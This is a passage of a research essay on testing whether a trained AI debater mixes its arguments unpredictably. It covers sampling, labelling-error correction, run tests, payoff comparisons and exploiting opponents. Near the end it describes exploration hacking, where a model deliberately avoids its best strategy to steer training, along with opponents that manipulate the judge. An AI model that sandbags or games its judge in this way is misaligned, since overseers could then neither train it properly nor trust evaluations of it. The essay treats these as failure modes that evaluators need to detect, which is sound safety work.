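Kenton and colleagues generated similar data while training a critic. They chose a turn at random, kept the debate up to that point fixed, and sampled several independent continuations. When the turn was the critic's, this produced several critiques of the same solution, which is the kind of sample needed to estimate strategy entropy. They used these samples to update the model but don't report how many of the critiques used each strategy.

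## Testing a trained debater for a mixed strategy

Suppose a trained debater argues that a town shouldn't build a bridge. It can object to the cost, the safety of the site or the delay before the bridge opens. The opponent has to submit its rebuttal at the same time as the speech, so it must guess which argument to rebut. The debater wins 20% of debates when the opponent guesses right and 80% when it guesses wrong.

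In equilibrium, the debater uses each argument a third of the time and wins 60% of debates. If its most common argument has probability $m$, the opponent does best by preparing for it, and the debater's exploitability is $0.6\,(m-\tfrac13)$. A debater that always objects to the cost has an exploitability of 0.4.

### Sampling one situation

To test whether the debater uses a mixed strategy, researchers have to sample its turn repeatedly with the same question, transcript so far and exact prompt. Each sample should start in a fresh context and cover the whole turn, including any private reasoning, because the debater may choose its argument there. If the real system supplies a new random string or draws a new checkpoint for every debate, the test has to do the same. A server that reuses one random seed could return the same speech every time, making a mixed strategy look pure.

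The researchers then use a judge's scores, as described earlier, to group the speeches by which rebuttals defeat them. A speech that argues from both cost and delay may survive a rebuttal of either one, and would then need its own group.

### How many speeches to sample

If a debater uses a strategy with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$. It takes 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a strategy that the debater uses 5% of the time, and 299 for one that it uses 1% of the time.

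Estimating the probabilities accurately takes more samples. If a strategy appears in a share $p$ of $n$ samples, the 95% confidence interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ on either side of $p$. With 100 samples and a share near one third, that is 9 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 950 samples.

These margins apply to each prompt separately. In the matching-pennies experiments, Foster collected enough replies from each downloadable model to estimate the pooled share with a margin of 2.6 points. But a single prompt version at one base prize had only 40 replies, or 10 for the commercial models, so the margins for a share near one half are about 15 and 31 points, respectively.

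Suppose 100 speeches by the bridge debater contain 40 objections to cost, 33 to safety and 27 to delay. An even mix would produce differences at least this large about 28% of the time, so the sample doesn't rule out equilibrium. But the 95% confidence interval for the share of cost objections runs from 30% to 50%, and at 50% the opponent would win ten more debates in every hundred.

Ciosek and colleagues' method of sampling until the entropy estimate is precise enough would help here, but it treats every label as correct.

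### Correcting for labelling errors

Labelling errors can make a debater with a pure strategy seem to mix. If a debater always objects to the cost, its true strategy entropy is zero. But if the grader mislabels 10% of its speeches, the measured entropy is 0.33 nats when the grader labels them all as delay and 0.39 nats when it splits them evenly between delay and safety.

When errors are spread evenly like this, the measured share of an argument is $0.9p + 0.05(1-p)$, where $p$ is its true share. Solving for $p$ gives

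$$p = \frac{\text{measured share} - 0.05}{0.85}.$$

Correcting the pure debater's measured shares of 90%, 5% and 5% gives 100%, 0% and 0%. The sample of 40, 33 and 27 becomes 41%, 33% and 26%, so the true mix is slightly less even than the labels suggest. Dividing by 0.85 also widens the interval for cost from about 10 points either way to 11.

Real grading errors are unlikely to be spread evenly across the labels. Delays often raise costs, so a grader would probably confuse the delay and cost arguments with each other more often than it would confuse either with the safety argument. The researchers then need a separate error rate for each pair of labels and have to solve the equations together.

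The labelling error rate is also an estimate. If people check 100 speeches and find 10 mistakes, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 5% to 18%. A debater whose speeches are labelled 90% cost and 10% delay could then be playing a pure strategy, with a 10% error rate, or could really object to delay about 5% of the time, with a 5% error rate. Collecting more speeches from the debater won't show which is true unless people also check more labels.

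### Separating mixing from dependence on the prompt

A debater's choice may depend on details of the prompt that have nothing to do with the debate, such as the order of the evidence. To measure this, researchers can sample from several versions of the prompt and split the pooled entropy:

$$H(S) = H(S\mid X) + I(S;X).$$

Here $S$ is the argument and $X$ is the prompt version. The conditional entropy $H(S\mid X)$ is the average strategy entropy within a version, and the mutual information $I(S;X)$ is the part of the pooled entropy that comes from differences between versions.

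Suppose one version lists the cost evidence first, the other lists the safety evidence first, and the debater always argues from the first item. If the researchers use both versions equally often, the pooled entropy is 0.69 nats. The entropy within each version is 0, so all 0.69 nats are mutual information between the version and the argument, and the debater isn't mixing.

Foster's data contain a less extreme case. When Gemma 4 answered without reasoning as Column, with a base prize of \$100 and the largest multiplier, it chose Left in 39.8% of replies overall, but the share ranged from 2.5% to 97.5% across the 12 versions of the prompt. The pooled entropy is 0.67 nats and the average within a version is only 0.32, so slightly more than half of the apparent randomness came from the letters and their order.

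With few samples per version, chance differences also look like dependence on the prompt. If a debater ignores the version and mixes evenly over three arguments, 12 versions with ten speeches each will show about 0.09 nats of mutual information on average. Researchers can estimate this amount by randomly reassigning the labels among versions and repeating the calculation. They can also test whether all versions share the same probabilities. Foster did this for the downloadable models' answers without reasoning at the two larger multipliers, and the test rejected identical probabilities across versions in 35 of 36 cases.

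### Independence over repeated rounds

If the debaters meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, each choice should also be unpredictable from the previous ones. One simple check is to count runs, or unbroken stretches of the same choice. Suppose the bridge debater uses each argument 20 times in 60 rounds. Independent choices would produce about 41 runs on average. A debater that never uses the same argument twice in a row produces 60. An opponent who notices this can rule out the last argument and guess right at least half the time, which gains the opponent at least 0.10. If the debater also goes through the arguments in a fixed order, the opponent gains the full 0.4.

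Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, applied this test to professional tennis players choosing whether to serve left or right, and found that overall they switched direction too often. In one set of 78 serves to John McEnroe, Jimmy Connors had 49 runs, while independent choices with the same numbers of left and right serves would average about 39. The test rejected independence in 5 of 40 sets of serves, compared with 2 expected by chance, and a joint test of all 40 gave $p=0.001$.

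Counting runs can miss other patterns. When Foster showed Gemma 4 its earlier choices and told it to choose a letter with probability one third, it chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 ten-choice sequences. Independent choices would produce that total in about 12. An opponent who saw the third use early in a sequence could predict the remaining choices with high confidence. Researchers should therefore also check whether the totals vary between sequences as much as they would if the choices were independent.

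Dependence between rounds isn't always a mistake. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, point out that a serve may work better or worse when the previous one went in the same direction, so the equilibrium probabilities can depend on recent serves. If repeating an argument makes it less persuasive to the judge, a debater may have a similar reason to switch.

### Comparing payoffs

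In equilibrium, every strategy that a player uses must earn the same average payoff, and unused strategies can't earn more. Otherwise the player could gain by switching. Walker and Wooders tested the first condition on 3,026 first serves from ten matches between top male tennis players. For each server and each side of the court, they compared how often the server won the point after serving left and after serving right. Overall, servers won 64% of points after serving left and 65% after serving right. Only 1 of the 40 comparisons was significant at the 5% level, and the joint test gave $p=0.852$.

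The test had a reasonable chance of detecting large errors. In Walker and Wooders' example, the receiver should expect a left serve two thirds of the time. If receivers did so only half the time, servers would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right, and the joint test would detect this with probability 0.58.

Comparing a tennis server's win rates across serve directions tests whether the receiver is mixing correctly. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) emphasize this point in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, a study of nearly 500,000 serves. They could not reject equal win rates for men. For women, win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver ranked above the median but not when she ranked below it.

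The same applies to the bridge debate. If the opponent prepares for an argument with probability $q$, that argument wins with probability $0.8-0.6q$. Equal win rates for the three arguments therefore show that the opponent prepares for each equally often, but the debater may still hardly mix. To test this, researchers should play each of the three rebuttals against it and compare the opponent's win rates. If the debater uses the three arguments in 41%, 33% and 26% of debates, the corresponding rebuttals win 45%, 40% and 36% of the time. If it used the arguments equally often, each rebuttal would win 40%.

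This comparison doesn't require labels for the speeches, but it needs many debates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the best and worst rebuttals, researchers would need about 460 debates with each rebuttal. If they instead run a few debates on each of many questions, the choice of statistical test matters, because Gauriot and colleagues show that a joint test Walker and Wooders used on tennis data rejects equilibrium too often when there are many matches with few points in each. Gauriot and colleagues use a version of Fisher's exact test instead.

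The grouping of strategies can also change the result. Anderson and colleagues added serves aimed at the receiver's body as a third direction and accounted for the score and recent serves. They then rejected equal win rates for most of the elite players they studied. They estimate that the best serving strategy would raise Rafael Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt. Picking the best strategy from noisy estimates exaggerates the gain, so they repeated the calculation with win probabilities drawn from their likely range of error, and the improvement remained.

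Ordinary debates contain no data on arguments that the debater never makes. Suppose the bridge debater never objects that the bridge would spoil the view. Researchers can supply the first sentence of that objection, let the debater finish it, and measure how often the objection wins against the opponent's usual rebuttals. Leaving the objection out is consistent with equilibrium if it wins 50% of debates, but if it wins 70%, the debater is leaving out its best argument.

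### Training an opponent

The methods so far detect only patterns and replies that researchers thought to test. A broader test freezes the debater and trains an opponent to beat it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) describes this approach for games too large to solve exactly. Once one player's policy is fixed, training the other is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and the trained player's average payoff estimates the value of the best reply.

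Playing against other strong players can't replace a search for the best reply, because it can understate how exploitable an agent is. In a small poker game, one of Timbers and colleagues' agents lost an average of 0.72 per game to a player close to equilibrium, while the best replies to it would have won about 2.4.

Researchers should run the trained opponent's final test on fresh debates, for the same reason that Foster's samples are split. They should also train a separate opponent for each role. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tests an agent that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, by training a separate opponent for each position in the bidding order.

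Exploitability is measured from the equilibrium payoff, which is unknown in a real debate. Timbers and colleagues avoid this problem by training a best reply to each player and adding the two replies' payoffs. Suppose a new opponent wins 45% of debates against the frozen debater, and a new debater wins 62% against the frozen original opponent. These win rates would add up to 100% if the original players were in equilibrium. They add up to 107%, so the original players' exploitabilities total at least 7 percentage points, apart from sampling error.

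An opponent can also learn to manipulate the judge, as Kenton and colleagues' critics showed, so its gain may have nothing to do with the debater's predictability. To tell these causes apart, researchers could train a second opponent against a version of the debater whose argument is chosen by an outside random draw with the equilibrium probabilities. If that opponent gains just as much, the debater's choice of argument isn't the problem.

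If the trained opponent gains nothing, the search may have missed a weakness. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on simple poker players whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player that always called, the trained opponent found only 69% of the possible gain, while a method built for poker found 99%. Against a player that acted at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the poker method only 65%. Researchers should therefore use more than one search method and check that each can beat a debater with a known weakness, such as making the same argument 60% of the time.

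The opponent might also avoid good replies on purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call this exploration hacking, where a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward because training would then reinforce it. One check they suggest is to train the second debater, Bob, further while holding the first, Alice, fixed. If Alice's reward doesn't fall much, they would take this as evidence that she was not exploration hacking.

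But Alice could avoid her best argument while Bob already plays the best reply to the arguments she does use. Training Bob further wouldn't reduce her reward, even though she could do better by using that argument. Detecting this would require training Alice against a frozen Bob, and even then she might keep avoiding the argument. The equilibrium in Buhl and colleagues' proposal also covers the players' policies over all debates, so a small average gain could still mean a large gain on a few questions.

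### Choices fixed by hidden details

The strongest objection to requiring random choice comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed in 1973 that players who seem to mix may each be making a definite choice for private reasons. Suppose the bridge debater slightly prefers one of the three arguments, and which one it prefers varies from debate to debate. When the opponent prepares for each argument equally often, all three win equally often, so even a slight preference determines the choice. If each argument is equally likely to be the favorite and the opponent can't tell which it is, the debater is as hard to predict as one that chooses at random.

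Harsanyi proved that almost all mixed equilibria of one-shot games arise in this way, as limits of equilibria in games where independent private differences in payoffs shrink to zero. The result doesn't extend to all games with several turns. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) proves a related result that doesn't need these payoff differences. Under fairly weak conditions on what players know, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that depends on private information, with little effect on anyone's average payoff.

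For a language model, the private information could be the order of exhibits in a file that only the debater sees. If the order is random and the debater always argues from the top exhibit, its strategy entropy is 0 given the full prompt, but an opponent who doesn't know the order can't predict the argument. For the entropy to measure unpredictability, $X$ should therefore include only what the opponent can see or infer.

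The weakness of this argument is that the details have to stay hidden, and an opponent with the same weights may be able to use them if they don't. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, one model played both debaters, with different prompts and private reasoning. If such an opponent also had the debater's full prompt and could run the model on it, one run would reveal any argument that the prompt determines. If the debater instead draws its argument at random, further runs reveal only the probabilities. For the bridge debater, the best an opponent could do is:

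| What the opponent knows | Debater wins if it uses the top exhibit | Debater wins if it draws at random |
|---|---|---|
| The public debate | 60% | 60% |
| Also the debater's weights | 60% | 60% |
| Also the order of the exhibits | 20% | 60% |

Sharing a model's weights may be less help in predicting it if the predictor doesn't run a copy. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how often they would show certain behaviors. Their predictions correlated only 0.24 on average with their actual behavior, even when they saw the exact test questions. An outside model given a record of a model's past behavior predicted that behavior better than the model itself did, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19.

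*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained to predict that same behavior. Other researchers attribute this to models being good at predicting any model similar to themselves. Whether the cause is introspection or similarity, an opponent with the same weights would have some advantage in predicting the debater.

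Researchers can measure how much the debater depends on secrecy by training three opponents with different access. The first sees only the public debate, the second also sees the debater's prompt, and the third can also run copies of the debater on that prompt. If the opponent's gain rises sharply when it gets the prompt, then hiding the prompt was protecting the debater.

### Whether payoffs are enough

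In the three-step proof game, mixed strategies with equal entropy differed greatly in exploitability, so entropy is a poor training target or pass criterion. An evaluation could leave entropy out and report only how much a trained opponent gains against the debater.

But a gain doesn't identify the fault behind it. Three versions of the bridge debater each let an opponent gain 0.10. One objects to cost half the time and uses the other two arguments a quarter of the time each. Another uses whichever argument the prompt lists first half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, over three versions of the prompt that each list a different argument first. The last never repeats the argument it used in the previous round and chooses evenly between the other two. Their strategy entropies in nats are:

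| Fault | Pooled | Given the prompt | Given the prompt and the last argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overuses cost | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Favors the first-listed argument | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Never repeats an argument | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

The first debater needs different probabilities. The second debater's choice needs to stop depending on the order of the list, and the third's needs to stop depending on its previous choice. Telling these cases apart would take several hundred speeches because 1.04 and 1.10 nats are close, and the argument frequencies would show the differences more clearly than the entropies.

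Strategy entropy is more useful for spotting a collapse during training. About a hundred speeches per prompt would be enough to detect a fall from 1.10 nats to near 0 on a fixed set of prompts, without training a new opponent at every checkpoint. Average token entropy takes even less work to measure, but it can only help decide when to sample and label speeches.
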